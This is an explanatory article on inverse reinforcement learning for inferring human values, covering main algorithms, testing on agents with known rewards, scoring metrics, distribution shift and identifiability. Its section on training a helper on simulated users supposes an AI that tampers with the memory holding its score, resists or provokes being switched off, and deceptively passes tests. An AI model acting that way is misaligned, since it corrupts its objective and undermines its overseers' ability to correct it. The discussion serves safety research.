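# Inverse reinforcement learning for recovering human values: testing on agents with known values and the distribution-shift problem

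## How inverse reinforcement learning infers what someone wants

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a family of machine-learning methods for inferring what a person, animal or program wants from its behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer writes down a goal as a numerical score, and the computer searches for behaviour that scores well. IRL instead starts with the behaviour and searches for the score. Engineers have used it to learn driving styles and predict taxi drivers' routes. Some AI safety researchers also see it as a way for machines to learn human values, which nobody knows how to write down in full.

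Values inferred by IRL can't be checked against a person's real values, because nobody can observe the real ones. Learning to drive doesn't have this problem, since an engineer can watch whether the car drives as the teacher did. One proposal is to test or train the inference on artificial agents whose values the experimenter chose, and then apply it to people. This works only if people resemble the artificial agents in the ways that matter, which depend on the assumptions built into IRL about the person being observed.

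### The parts of the problem

Suppose Ana works in an office and goes down to the canteen for lunch. The canteen always has cake, but the salad can run out. The *states* are the situations Ana can be in: at her desk, at the counter with both dishes out, or at the counter with only cake left. The *actions* are what she can do in each state. At her desk she can take the stairs or the slow lift, and at the counter she can take cake, or salad if there is any left. *Transitions* are the probabilities that an action in one state leads to another state. Say the stairs get Ana to the counter in time for salad with probability 0.8, and the lift with probability 0.4.

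A *reward function* represents Ana's values formally by giving each state, or each state and action, a number for how much she wants it. In this example, it gives 1 to taking salad and 0 to everything else. *Discounting* shrinks rewards that come later. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, a reward one step away counts for 0.9 of its full amount, and a reward two steps away for 0.81. The value of an action, written Q(s,a), is the reward that action a brings in state s plus the discounted reward Ana can expect afterwards if she chooses well from then on. The value is 0.9 × 0.8 × 1 = 0.72 for the stairs and 0.36 for the lift. The states, actions, probabilities of moving between states, reward function and discount factor together make up a Markov decision process.

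Ana's *policy* is the action she takes in each state, or the probability that she takes each action. The *planner* is the process that turns her reward function into that policy, including any biases and slips. With a flawless planner, Ana always takes the stairs and chooses the salad whenever there is any. With a more ordinary planner, she sometimes takes the lift out of habit and gives in to cake on some Fridays, even though her reward function is the same.

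In IRL, Ana is the *demonstrator*, the agent whose behaviour the observer watches. The observer has a model of the canteen and a record of what Ana did, and tries to infer her reward function. In 1998 Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, defined the problem as determining the reward function an agent is optimising, given measurements of its behaviour in a variety of circumstances and of its sensory inputs, and a model of its environment. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007) repeats this definition.

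Economists have long used a similar method, called revealed preference, to infer people's tastes from their purchases. AIhub's *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning* (2023) explains that work on eliciting preferences typically deals with single decisions, while IRL deals with sequences of them. Sequences help because the steps leading up to a choice can also be evidence of what someone wants. Taking the stairs seems unrelated to food, but an observer who knows that salad runs out and cake does not can count Ana's trip down the stairs as weak evidence that she wants the salad.

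If Ana takes the stairs, that is weak evidence of any further goal, because she might just like stairs. Many reward functions fit the same behaviour, so every inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) method needs a rule for choosing among them. It also needs an assumption about the planner, meaning how the person chooses actions given their reward function. Without that assumption, we can't infer anything about the reward from behaviour. The main methods differ in both the rule and the assumption they use.

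### Maximum margin: the demonstrator beats the alternatives

The first algorithms assumed the simplest possible planner, one that always acts optimally. *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) describes the full set of reward functions under which an observed policy would be optimal. This set is very large, and it even includes a reward of zero everywhere, which makes every policy equally good. To choose from the set, the paper uses a heuristic that favours the reward function separating the observed policy most sharply from the alternatives, which linear programming can find efficiently. If Ana always takes salad, the method favours a reward function on which cake would have been clearly worse over one on which it would have been nearly as good.

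Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, relaxed the assumption about the demonstrator, whom they took to be "trying (without necessarily succeeding)" to maximise a reward. In exchange they restricted the reward. It had to be a weighted sum of known features, such as whether a car has just hit another or which lane it is in. The value of any policy is then the weights multiplied by the policy's *feature expectations*, meaning how much of each feature it accumulates on average, with later amounts discounted. The algorithm runs in a loop:

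1. Estimate the demonstrator's feature expectations from the recorded behaviour.
2. Find the weights on which the demonstrator outscores every policy found so far by the widest margin.
3. Use ordinary reinforcement learning to find the best policy for those weights, and add it to the collection.
4. Stop when the margin has shrunk below a small threshold ε.

When the loop stops, some mixture of the collected policies has nearly the same feature expectations as the demonstrator. Two policies with nearly equal feature expectations earn nearly equal reward, whatever the true weights are. The learner therefore performs about as well as the demonstrator under the demonstrator's own reward function, even if the learner's weights are wrong. Abbeel and Ng say that their method may never recover the true reward.

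The researchers tested the algorithm on a simulated highway, where one of them drove for two minutes in each of five styles. The algorithm reproduced all five, and the weights mostly made sense. The collision weight was −0.077 for the "nice" driver and +0.234 for the "nasty" driver, who hit as many cars as possible. A third style kept to the middle lane and ignored other cars, crashing into any that were in the way. Its collision weight was close to zero (0.009), while its weight for the middle lane was 0.813. This is a good result for driving, but the guarantee is less comforting for values, because a method that matches Ana's feature expectations will also reproduce her choice of cake on Friday, whether or not she wanted it.

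### Bayesian IRL and the noisy demonstrator

Ramachandran and Amir dropped the search for a single answer. A typical record of behaviour contains too little information to pin down one reward function, they argued, so the output should be a probability for each candidate. The observer starts with a prior, P(R), which says how plausible each reward function R is before any behaviour comes in. Bayes' rule then updates it:

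P(R | behaviour) ∝ P(behaviour | R) × P(R)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". The middle term is where the planner enters, because it says how likely the behaviour would be if R were the demonstrator's reward. Ramachandran and Amir assumed a demonstrator who tries to maximise reward and whose policy does not change over time, but who makes errors, with bad errors rarer than small ones:

P(a|s) ∝ exp(β Q(s,a))

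This is *Boltzmann rationality*, named after the physicist whose formula for the energies of particles has the same form. The constant β (Ramachandran and Amir write α) measures how reliably the demonstrator picks the better action. The demonstrator chooses at random when β = 0 and comes closer to always choosing the best action as β grows.

Suppose Ana is back at the counter and both dishes are available. Hypothesis A is that she values salad at 1 and cake at 0, and hypothesis B is the reverse. Her choice ends the task, so Q equals the reward. With β = 1, the probability that she takes salad is e¹ / (e¹ + e⁰) = 0.731 under A and 0.269 under B. Each salad she takes therefore multiplies the odds in favour of A by 0.731 / 0.269, or about 2.72. If the observer starts at 50%, one salad raises the probability of A to 73%, a second to 88% and a third to about 95%. An observer who started at 10%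 would reach only 69% after the same three lunches.

Under A, the stairs are worth 0.72 and the lift 0.36, so Ana takes the stairs with probability 0.589. Under B, the cake will be there either way, so the two routes are worth the same and she takes the stairs with probability 0.5. Seeing her take the stairs down once raises the observer's probability for A from 50% to 54%.

So far the observer has inferred only which dish Ana prefers. To infer how much she prefers it, the observer has to assume a value for β. Suppose Ana takes salad at eight of ten lunches, which gives odds of 4 to 1. Under the Boltzmann formula, the odds equal exp(β × gap), where the gap is the difference in reward between the dishes, so β × gap = ln 4 ≈ 1.39. The gap is therefore 1.39 if β is 1 and 0.69 if β is 2. The observer would infer different gaps from the same ten lunches depending on how reliably they assume Ana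 chooses the dish she prefers. A helper choosing only between the dishes would pick salad either way, but the size of the gap matters when the helper has to weigh the salad against something else. Suppose the salad costs more, and the helper knows from another source that the extra money is worth 1 to Ana on the same scale. The helper should buy the salad if the gap is 1.39 but not if it is 0.69.

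Nobody can list every reward function when there are more than a handful of states, so Ramachandran and Amir sampled from the posterior with a random walk through the space of rewards. They also proved that the policy with the lowest expected loss is the one that is optimal for the average reward function, weighted by probability. When the demonstrator's policy is optimal and fully known, they showed that Ng and Russell's algorithm is a special case that finds the most probable reward function under one particular prior.

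The experiments used random environments with 10 to 1,000 states and two kinds of simulated demonstrator. One learned its policy by trial and error, with training stopped slightly before the policy became optimal. The other planned only a fixed number of steps ahead. In both cases, the Bayesian method came closer to the true rewards than Ng and Russell's algorithm. Neither demonstrator followed the Boltzmann formula exactly, so the method could tolerate some error in its assumptions about how the demonstrator chose actions. But these errors were mild, because both agents were nearly competent and neither had been given a systematic bias.

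### Maximum entropy: probabilities for whole plans

Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, came to a similar formula from another starting point. Like Abbeel and Ng, they wanted a model whose feature counts match the demonstrator's. Many models do. Some of them favour one path over another for no reason that the features supply, and Ziebart and colleagues chose the one that adds no such preference. In a world without chance events, this model makes the probability of a whole path proportional to the exponential of its total reward:

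P(path) ∝ exp(total reward of the path)

Paths with equal reward are equally likely, and better paths are exponentially likelier.

The path model resembles Boltzmann rationality, but their predictions can differ. Ziebart and colleagues give the example of three equally good routes between two points. At the first fork, one branch is a complete route (the first route) and the other leads to a second fork, where the remaining two routes divide. A traveller who applies the Boltzmann formula at each fork takes the first route half the time and each of the others a quarter of the time. The path model gives each route a probability of one third. If a traveller with no preference takes each route equally often, an observer using the fork-by-fork model would therefore infer that the traveller dislikes the first route.

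Most later work uses a refinement, maximum *causal* entropy IRL, which correctly handles chance events that the demonstrator cannot foresee. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, called it the most popular formulation of IRL at the time. Its demonstrator maximises reward plus an entropy bonus for keeping its choices random. The policy has the same exponential form as before, but Q now includes future bonuses, so a branch that leads to two good routes has a higher Q than a branch that leads to one. In the three-route example, each route again has a probability of one third.

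Ziebart and colleagues tested their original version on real people. They collected satellite positioning data from 25 taxi drivers around Pittsburgh over twelve weeks, covering more than 100,000 miles of driving, and modelled the road network with over 300,000 states. The features included road type, speed, number of lanes and kind of turn. When the model was given the start and end of a trip it had not seen, its most likely route shared 78.8% of its distance with the one the driver took. The figure was 77.3% for the fork-by-fork Boltzmann model, 75.3% for a maximum-margin model and 72.4% for simply predicting the fastest route. The ranking is fairly clear, though the gaps are small. The test measured how well each method predicted routes. It could not show whether the learned weights were correct, because nobody knew how the drivers really traded off time against stress or fuel.

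*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) explains that dynamic discrete choice, a model from economics, leads to the same mathematics. In this model the person makes no errors. Each option comes with a random extra payoff that the person sees and the observer does not, and if these payoffs follow the Gumbel distribution, which is roughly bell-shaped, the choices take the exponential form. This is slightly unsettling for someone interested in values, because the two models fit the data equally well but disagree about what the person wanted. Ramachandran and Amir's β describes how good the demonstrator is at choosing, so in their model Ana's Friday cake is a slip, whereas in the economists' model she really did want cake that day.

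### Adversarial IRL: scaling up with neural networks

The methods so far need either a short list of features or a small world. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, brought neural networks to the problem, for tasks such as controlling simulated robots with many joints. They kept the maximum causal entropy demonstrator and changed the way of fitting it. Two networks train against each other. One is a policy that produces behaviour. The other, the discriminator, learns to tell the policy's moves from the demonstrator's, and it has a special form:

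D(s,a) = exp(f(s,a)) / (exp(f(s,a)) + π(a|s))

Here π(a|s) is the probability that the current policy takes action a in state s, and f is the part that the network learns. Each round, the discriminator gets better at distinguishing the policy's behavior from the demonstrator's. Its output becomes a reward, and the policy trains on that reward to become harder to distinguish from the demonstrator. When the policy matches the demonstrator, D is one half everywhere.

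At that point f describes how good each action is *in this environment*, which mixes what the demonstrator wants with how the environment works. Fu and colleagues therefore split f into a reward term that depends only on the state and a second term that absorbs the rest. They proved that the first term equals the true reward up to a constant if the true reward also depends only on the state, the same action in the same state always has the same result, and the demonstrator is optimal in the entropy-bonus sense. The last condition roughly held in their experiments, because the demonstrators were programs that the experimenters had trained on the true reward before hiding it from the learner.

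### Why not just copy the behaviour?

Copying a demonstrator's actions is often easier than inferring their reward function. A network can learn directly from examples which action the demonstrator takes in each state. Abbeel and Ng argued for learning the reward because it is the "most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task". Arora and Doshi (2018), in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, credit Russell with the point that a reward function still applies when the environment changes, while a policy may not. For example, if the canteen moves its cakes to where the salads were, someone who copies the movements Ana made to get a salad will get cake instead.

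Fu and colleagues tested this by training a simulated four-legged "ant" to run forwards, then disabling and shrinking two of its legs. A policy copied from the healthy ant failed to move forward, scoring −58.8. A new policy trained on the inferred reward turned the ant to face forward and had it crawl on its hind legs, scoring 130.3. Training on the true reward gave 315.5, so the inferred reward was far from perfect, but it carried over to the altered ant better than the copied policy did. On the standard ant task, where nothing changed between training and test, copying scored higher than adversarial IRL, at 1,358.7 against 1,238.6.

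Copying also becomes less reliable over long tasks. A copied policy that makes one mistake lands in a state the demonstrator never visited, where it has no examples to follow and is more likely to make another. Sun and van der Schaar (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, cite a bound under which the expected number of mistakes can grow with the square of the task's length.

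But the exact reward is not always worth having. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* proves that every reward function that fits the behaviour under the maximum entropy model gives the same comparison between policies in the same environment. The exact reward matters when the environment or the discount factor changes, or when someone wants to read the reward itself, and learning human values involves both.

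Everyday chatbots already rely on a relative of IRL. Sun and van der Schaar treat writing text as a decision process in which the state is the text so far, the action is the next word or piece of a word, and the reward function is missing. Developers commonly ask people which of two answers is better and fit a reward model to their replies, usually with the same exponential formula used for Ana's choice of dish. This method learns from stated comparisons instead of the demonstrations used in classical IRL.

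### The case for learning human values this way

Russell's argument starts from the fact that people have trouble saying what they want. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives two examples of hand-written goals that go wrong. King Midas asked that everything he touched turn to gold, and a vacuum robot rewarded for cleaning up dirt can earn more by dumping the dirt out and cleaning it up again. Such errors get worse as machines become more capable. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, Russell proposes that a machine's only objective should be to realise human preferences, that it should start out uncertain what they are, and that human behaviour should be its ultimate source of information about them. This can work even if people can't articulate their values, as long as they act on them at least some of the time.

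In a 2015 interview, Quanta Magazine's *Concerns of an Artificial Intelligence Pioneer*, Russell allowed that human values might always remain somewhat mysterious, but he hoped for a proof that a machine could "get" most of what behaviour does reveal. Critics have asked whose values the machine would have. Noema's *Human-Compatible AI* quotes Russell's reply that nobody he knows of in the field thinks there is a single universal set to put in.

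Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Abbeel and Russell (2016) formalized this idea as a cooperative game in which a human and a robot both earn reward according to the human's reward function, which only the human knows at the start. The robot earns reward when Ana gets her salad, not when it gets one for itself. A person who knows that the robot is learning also has a reason to teach it, whereas classical IRL assumes that the person just pursues their own goals optimally.

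The most far-reaching version is ambitious value learning, which Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, describes in *What is ambitious value learning?* (2018). It aims to learn an explicit utility function that captures "what humans care about", and then to have an AI maximise it. A utility function here is a reward function that may depend on the whole history of events. The strongest reason to learn the reward and not just the behaviour is that imitation can at best match human performance, while a machine with the right utility function could do better by people than they can do for themselves.

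This is also where the assumption about the planner starts to matter. To do better than people, a machine has to know which of their choices were mistakes, and people's mistakes do not follow the Boltzmann formula neatly. Shah introduced the idea to argue that it is difficult and probably the wrong thing to aim for. In the comments on the post, one reader objected that someone with different life experiences would end up with different values, so there may be no complete utility function to find. Shah suggested starting from the person as they are now, but granted that anyone who presses the objection has good reason to think the whole framework is doomed.

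The same reader proposed asking people how they want their lives to go and trusting the answer. Shah pointed out that this also assumes a model of human mistakes, in which people can be wrong about anything except how they want their lives to go, and that this model could be false. For instance, people might say they want to be free of an AI's influence when they would have been better off letting it argue with them about what they care about.

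## The proposal to test the inference on agents whose values are known

We can't verify an inference about Ana's values by checking it against her lunches or her own account of them. If an observer infers that she prefers salad and Ana insists that she prefers cake, either the observer or Ana may be wrong.

An experimenter writes an artificial agent's reward function, so researchers can check what a method infers against the correct answer. The proposal is to run the method on many of these *sampled agents* before anyone uses it on people.

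### How the test works

1. Draw a reward function, a planner and an environment at random from a range that the experimenter chose.
2. Let the agent act, and record its behaviour.
3. Give the inference method the record and a model of the environment, but keep the reward function hidden.
4. Infer a reward function, or a probability for each candidate.
5. Score the answer against the true reward, then start again with a new agent.

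Suppose the draw produces an imitation Ana who values salad at 1 and cake at 0, chooses by the Boltzmann formula with β = 1, and eats at a counter where both dishes are always out. She eats three lunches. An observer who knows the formula and starts out thinking she is equally likely to prefer either dish will conclude that she probably prefers the one she took more often. She takes salad with probability 0.731 each time, so the observer gets the right answer in 82% of runs. The errors in the other 18% come from the randomness in her choices, and a better method couldn't remove them without seeing more lunches.

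The mix of rewards, planners and environments in step 1 is the *training distribution*. The experimenter should choose it carefully, because a method can look excellent on easy agents. Some of the agents should be irrational, since people are. *Value Learning for Irrational Toy Models* (orthonormal, 2017) describes a simple irrational agent that has three preference orderings and no single reward function. It takes an action if that action beats all the others on at least two of the orderings, and otherwise picks at random.

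Such an agent's choices can form a cycle. Suppose an imitation Ana ranks cake over soup over salad for taste, soup over salad over cake for health, and salad over cake over soup for speed. Given two dishes at a time, she picks cake over soup, soup over salad, and salad over cake. No set of numbers assigned to the dishes fits these choices. An observer who used the Boltzmann formula and saw each pair equally often would conclude that she likes all three equally and chooses at random.

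There is no true reward to score that conclusion against, so orthonormal suggested a weaker standard. If one outcome ranks above another in all three orderings, the method should never bring about the worse one when it could bring about the better one.

Human brains are harder to interpret than this toy example, as orthonormal went on to explain. People seem to have some internal sense of how desirable outcomes are, but an observer can't assume that they reliably act on it or that it reflects all the important information. It isn't clear whether this sense evaluates states or actions in those states. There is some hope, because the brain seems to turn observations into evaluations and evaluations into actions, and those steps must work reasonably well. But inferring the evaluations would take far more than the cooperative game of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues can provide.

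### Checking a method, fitting a planner, training a network

The simplest use of sampled agents is to test an existing method, as Ramachandran and Amir did when they compared their algorithm with Ng and Russell's on simulated demonstrators. The test only measures how often the method fails and isn't used to change it.

Sampled agents can also help to build the planner that the method assumes. An experimenter who knows an agent's reward and sees its behaviour can infer how the agent chooses its actions given that reward. The experimenter fits a planner to many pairs of reward and behaviour, holds it fixed, and then searches for the reward that best explains a new agent's behaviour. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward Inference*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tried learning the planner instead of assuming a particular bias such as short-sightedness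 or risk aversion. They used a differentiable planner, which ordinary neural-network training can adjust, and got mixed results.

*Supervised reward inference* uses no explicit planner. It trains a neural network to predict an agent's true reward function from its behaviour. If training penalises the squared error, the ideal network outputs the average of the reward functions of all the sampled agents that would have behaved in the same way.

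This makes the choice of sampled agents matter much more. Suppose half the agents value salad at 1 and cake at 0, the other half have the reverse values, and all of them choose with β = 1. After seeing an agent choose salad once, the ideal network gives salad a reward of 0.73. If only a tenth of the sampled agents prefer salad, it gives 0.23 after the same choice. The network has learned both a prior and a planner from the agents, though the experimenter never gave it either, and it will apply them to Ana.

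### Scoring the answer

*Regret* is the most practical score. The experimenter finds the best policy for the inferred reward, runs it, and measures how much true reward it loses:

regret = true reward of the best policy − true reward of the policy planned from the inferred reward

Suppose the canteen now serves four dishes. The table shows an imitation Ana's true reward for each, and two attempts to infer it.

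| | True reward | Inference A | Inference B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salad | 10 | 9 | 10 |
| Soup | 9 | 10 | 0 |
| Cake | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| Bread | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Regret with every dish out | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Regret when the salad has run out | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| EPIC distance from the true reward | 0 | 0.08 | 0.67 |

When every dish is available, inference B looks perfect, because a helper using it brings Ana salad. When the salad runs out, the same helper brings her cake, which she values at 1, instead of soup, which she values at 9. Regret depends on the environment in which the experimenter measures it, so low regret in one environment doesn't rule out errors that only show up in another. This is a problem because one of the main reasons to learn a reward function is to use it in new environments.

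*Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison* (EPIC), the last row of the table, compares the reward functions themselves without planning anything. It first removes differences that can't affect which policy is best. The main one is *potential shaping*, which is like a bonus for entering a state that the agent pays back on leaving it. Formally, shaping adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from state s to state s′, where Φ can be any function of the state. EPIC then takes the correlation ρ between the two cleaned-up rewards over a chosen mix of transitions, and turns it into a distance:

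distance = √((1 − ρ) / 2)

The distance is 0 for rewards that differ only in shaping, scale or a constant, and 1 for exact opposites. Choosing a dish is a single decision with no later steps, so shaping plays no role and the figures in the table come from the correlation alone, with each dish counting equally. Inference A scores much better than B, which seems right for a helper who will face many different menus. But someone has to choose the mix of transitions, and an error about a situation that is rare in that mix barely changes the distance, even if that situation matters most.

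*Standardised Reward Comparison* (STARC) is a family of distances with a tighter link to regret. These distances also remove irrelevant differences and rescale the rewards before comparing them. Choosing between policies by one reward can never lose much by the other if the two are close, but it would lose a lot for some pair of policies if they are far apart. This guarantee concerns the worst case in a given environment, which a helper may never meet. Neither EPIC nor STARC applies to orthonormal's agent, because it has no single true reward to measure from.

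Bayesian methods output probabilities, so an experimenter can also check their *calibration*. When the observer is 80% confident, it should be right about 80% of the time. Suppose half the agents prefer salad, and the observer assumes β = 1, but the experimenter built the agents with β = 0.2, so they choose much more randomly than the observer expects. After an agent chooses salad three times in a row, the observer is 95% confident that the agent prefers salad, but only 65% of the agents with that record do.

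Good calibration can be easy to achieve, though. An observer who ignores the lunches and answers 50% every time is perfectly calibrated on this sample. If the experimenter draws the agents from the observer's own prior and planner, exact Bayesian inference is guaranteed to be calibrated. The test can then reveal a bug in the code or a poor approximation, but passing it is no evidence that the prior and planner suit people.

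### The same test in psychology

Cognitive scientists who fit models with parameters such as β to people's choices run a very similar test called *parameter recovery*. They pick parameter settings, simulate a participant's choices under those settings, fit the model to the simulated choices, and compare the fitted parameters with the originals. It makes sense to do this before fitting the model to real people, because a procedure that can't recover the parameters when the model is true by construction is unlikely to recover them when the model is at best roughly true.

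From the ten lunches, an observer inferred that β × gap was 1.39, where the gap is the difference in reward between salad and cake. A simulated Ana with that value takes salad with probability 0.8. She takes exactly eight salads in only 30% of ten-lunch runs, and in 11% she takes salad every time, which makes the best-fitting value infinite. With 1,000 lunches, the estimate falls between about 1.23 and 1.54 in 95% of runs. But no number of lunches would recover β and the gap separately.

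Failing this test is informative, but passing it shows only that the procedure works on participants who follow the model, and real people may not. Researchers can also test *model recovery* by simulating participants from several rival models, fitting every model to each participant, and counting how often the one that generated the data fits best. This helps them avoid confusing the rival models with one another, but real people may not follow any of them.

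### Training a helper on simulated users

The most ambitious version of the proposal would train an AI to act on the values it infers. A *predictor* shares a virtual world with a simulated *user*, whose utility function the designers know. The designers score the predictor on how well it identifies the user's goal and how good its own actions are by the user's values. The predictor trains with many kinds of simulated user before it interacts with real people.

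AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, inspired the proposal. Nobody could write down what makes a good Go move, but a neural network learned to find good moves. A computer can easily check who won a game of Go, but it can't check whether an action was good by human values. Simulated users are supposed to supply the missing score.

The score uses the user's values as they were at the start, so the predictor gains nothing by changing them. Scoring its actions along the way also discourages harmful ways of finding out what the user wants. Supporters hope this would help with the off-switch problem. A robot that earns points for making tea has a reason to stop people from switching it off, and if it earns more points for being switched off, it has a reason to provoke them into doing so. A predictor that earns points by the user's values should do neither, because the user would dislike both.

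However, the skill might not carry over from simulated users to people. Training data never fully determines how a network behaves on cases unlike those it was trained on. For example, if no simulated user has an unwanted addiction, the predictor may infer that a smoker who wants to quit simply likes smoking.

Supporters compare the plan with OpenAI's training of a robot hand in simulation. The engineers varied the simulator's physical settings, and the controller learned a skill general enough to work on a real hand. Supporters reason that a predictor trained on enough kinds of user might also work on humans. The analogy is fair for the training but poor for checking the result. The engineers could see whether the real hand dropped what it was holding, but there may be no comparable visible sign when a predictor misreads a person's values.

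Supporters also suggest adversarial training, which means searching for users that the predictor gets wrong and training on those. This search can only cover users that the designers know how to simulate. Another suggestion is to have the predictor reproduce the neural network inside a simulated user, as a demanding test of whether it understands that user. This test would be hard to run on a human brain, and a deceptive predictor might pass it anyway.

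Another objection is that new actions become available after training. Suppose the simulator stores the user's final score in a slot of the computer's memory. The predictor might learn to satisfy the user, or it might learn to maximise the number in that slot. Both goals lead to the same behaviour inside a secure simulation, but they lead to different behaviour once the predictor is capable enough to write to the memory itself.

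Training never discourages the predictor from tampering, because the predictor never has the chance to tamper. So a supporter can't settle the matter by replying that training never rewards tampering either, just as AlphaGo never earned anything by drawing smiley faces on the board. A better reply is that the designers could build some opportunities for shortcuts into the simulation. They could let the predictor alter the user's mind, or include a user who loves rolling a rock up a hill, and mark the predictor down if it vibrates the rock at the summit to increase the number of arrivals. This should work for the shortcuts the designers think of.

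A predictor can't learn human values until it is strong enough to model a person, and by then it may be dangerous before it has learned them. Once it leaves the simulation, it has no score to learn from. It could keep learning about the world by using its current picture of human values as the score, but any mistake in that picture would then affect everything it did next. Supporters would limit the damage by having the AI settle for good outcomes, because pushing for the very best might exploit the mistake.

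Jacob Cannell proposes a related plan in *Learning Other's Values or Empowerment in simulation sandboxes is all you need*. Engineers would use measurable tests of alignment in simulated worlds, where failures do no harm, and improve their designs by trial and error. The designs would build on the mechanisms behind empathy and altruism in the human brain. When people's values are hard to learn, an AI could fall back on "empowerment", which means protecting their ability to get whatever they turn out to want. For example, a helper who keeps both dishes available for Ana doesn't need to know which she prefers.

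Cannell relies more on repeated redesign and less on a single trained skill carrying over, but the tests still have to "capture the essence and distribution of the true problem in reality". This is the right requirement, but it's hard to see how an engineer could confirm that a simulation meets it without already knowing a lot about how people's values show up in their behaviour.

### How people can fall outside the sample

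*Distribution shift* is any difference between the sampled agents and the people the method is later used on. The people may, for example, want things that the agents don't. If every sampled agent cares only about food but Ana goes to the canteen to see a friend, the method cannot represent her motive. If the friend always sits by the cakes, the method will probably infer that Ana goes there for cake.

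People may also choose differently from agents with the same reward. *Human irrationality* (2021) describes an agent that stands near a hole and can go up or down for one of two rewards. A rational agent moves away from the hole whichever reward is larger. An optimistic one goes for the larger reward despite the risk. An observer who had only met rational agents might conclude that the optimist doesn't mind falling in. An observer who correctly modeled how each agent plans would learn more from the optimist, because only the optimist's move reveals which reward is larger.

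Simulated environments also differ from real ones. A simulated canteen has a few dishes, some stairs and a lift, while a real one has queues and colleagues who comment on what other people eat. Ana may be reacting to things that the observer's list of states leaves out. The predictor that gains access to its own memory is also in a new environment, although there the helper's options have changed, not the user's.

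Finally, the same behaviour can reflect different rewards in the sampled agents than in people. Suppose nine in ten sampled agents who take cake every Friday prefer cake. Among real office workers with the same record, perhaps only half do, and the rest are giving in to temptation. A network trained on the sample would assign a 90% probability to each worker preferring cake. This can happen when the mix of rewards or planners differs between the sample and people, so it overlaps with the other kinds of shift. It is harder to detect than behaviour that no sampled agent would produce, because every record resembles records in the sample.

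## Proofs about what behaviour alone can reveal

Suppose an observer follows Ana for so long that they know her whole policy, meaning what she does, or how often she does each thing, in every situation that can arise. This eliminates sampling error, such as the 18% of wrong answers after three lunches. Any remaining ambiguity is a limit on inverse reinforcement learning itself, and more data won't remove it. A reward function is *identifiable* if unlimited data would single it out, and *partially identifiable* if that data would only narrow it down to a set. The size of that set depends mostly on what the observer can assume about how well Ana chooses.

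### When the demonstrator chooses well

Even if Ana always takes the best action available, her behaviour doesn't reveal her exact reward function. Amin and Singh (2016) separated two reasons for this in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*.

One reason is that the same wants can be written down in many ways, which Amin and Singh call representational unidentifiability. If we add a constant to the reward of every state, or multiply every reward by the same positive number, Ana behaves identically in every possible environment. Rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four states represent the same incentives as 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. Amin and Singh compare this to counting money in cents instead of dollars. This ambiguity is harmless for a helper who serves only Ana, but a helper who has to give the last salad to either Ana or a colleague would need to put their rewards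 on a common scale, which their behaviour doesn't supply.

A reward of zero everywhere fits whatever Ana does, in any number of environments. Amin and Singh do not fault a method for failing to detect it. An agent with this reward may behave exactly like an agent that loves salad, so a method that always detected zero reward would sometimes wrongly attribute it to the agent that loves salad.

The other reason, experimental unidentifiability, is that Ana may never face a choice that reveals some of her preferences. If the salad never runs out, we can't tell from her lunches whether she prefers soup to cake. An experimenter can fix this by changing the environment.

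*Potential shaping*, the bonus that EPIC removes before comparing two rewards, creates a more troublesome ambiguity. It adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from state s to state s′, where Φ gives each state a number. Along any path, after discounting, the amount added for entering a state cancels the amount subtracted for leaving it. The total reward changes only by the Φ of the starting state, which Ana's choices can't affect.

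For example, let Φ be 1 for the counter with both dishes out and 0 everywhere else. Ana's original reward was 1 for taking salad and 0 for everything else. Under the shaped reward, she gets 0.9 for reaching the counter in time, 0 for taking the salad, and −1 for taking cake when she could have had salad. The stairs are still worth 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 and the lift is still worth 0.36. At the counter, salad still beats cake by 1. Ana would therefore behave the same way whether she enjoys salad or instead enjoys arriving on time, feels nothing about eating the salad and dislikes passing it up.

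Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out exactly how much ambiguity remains in a single environment. Their demonstrator is the maximum causal entropy one, who maximises reward plus a bonus for keeping choices random. The observer can pick any number v(s) for each state, to stand for how good it is to be there, and exactly one reward function f will then fit the policy:

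f(s,a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ Σ T(s′|s,a) v(s′)

In this formula, π(a|s) is the probability that the demonstrator takes action a in state s, T(s′|s,a) is the probability that the action leads to s′, and the sum runs over every possible next state. The constant λ weights the entropy bonus and plays the same role as 1/β. In a world with 1,000 states and ten actions, the reward function consists of 10,000 numbers. The policy provides only 9,000 independent numbers, because the ten probabilities in each state must add up to 1, so 1,000 numbers remain free, one for each state. Behaviour in one environment reveals only the combined effect of an action's immediate reward and the later rewards it leads to.

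### How a second environment helps

A change in the environment can distinguish the two reward functions. The shaped reward depends on where Ana ends up, so an observer who writes it as a reward for actions has to average over the possible outcomes. This gives the stairs a reward of 0.72 and the lift 0.36, as if Ana liked them for their own sake. If the canteen then starts making enough salad for everyone, the stairs and the lift become equally good if Ana just wants salad, but the stairs are still better by 0.36 if she has the action reward. An observer who sees her start taking the lift can rule out the action reward.

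Cao and colleagues proved that two environments with suitably different transitions, discount factors, or both are enough to determine the reward function up to a constant. As *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains, two environments fail to identify the true reward if shaping it one way in the first and another way in the second produces the same false reward. The scale is no longer ambiguous either, because the observer knows λ and therefore how much randomness to expect for a given gap in reward.

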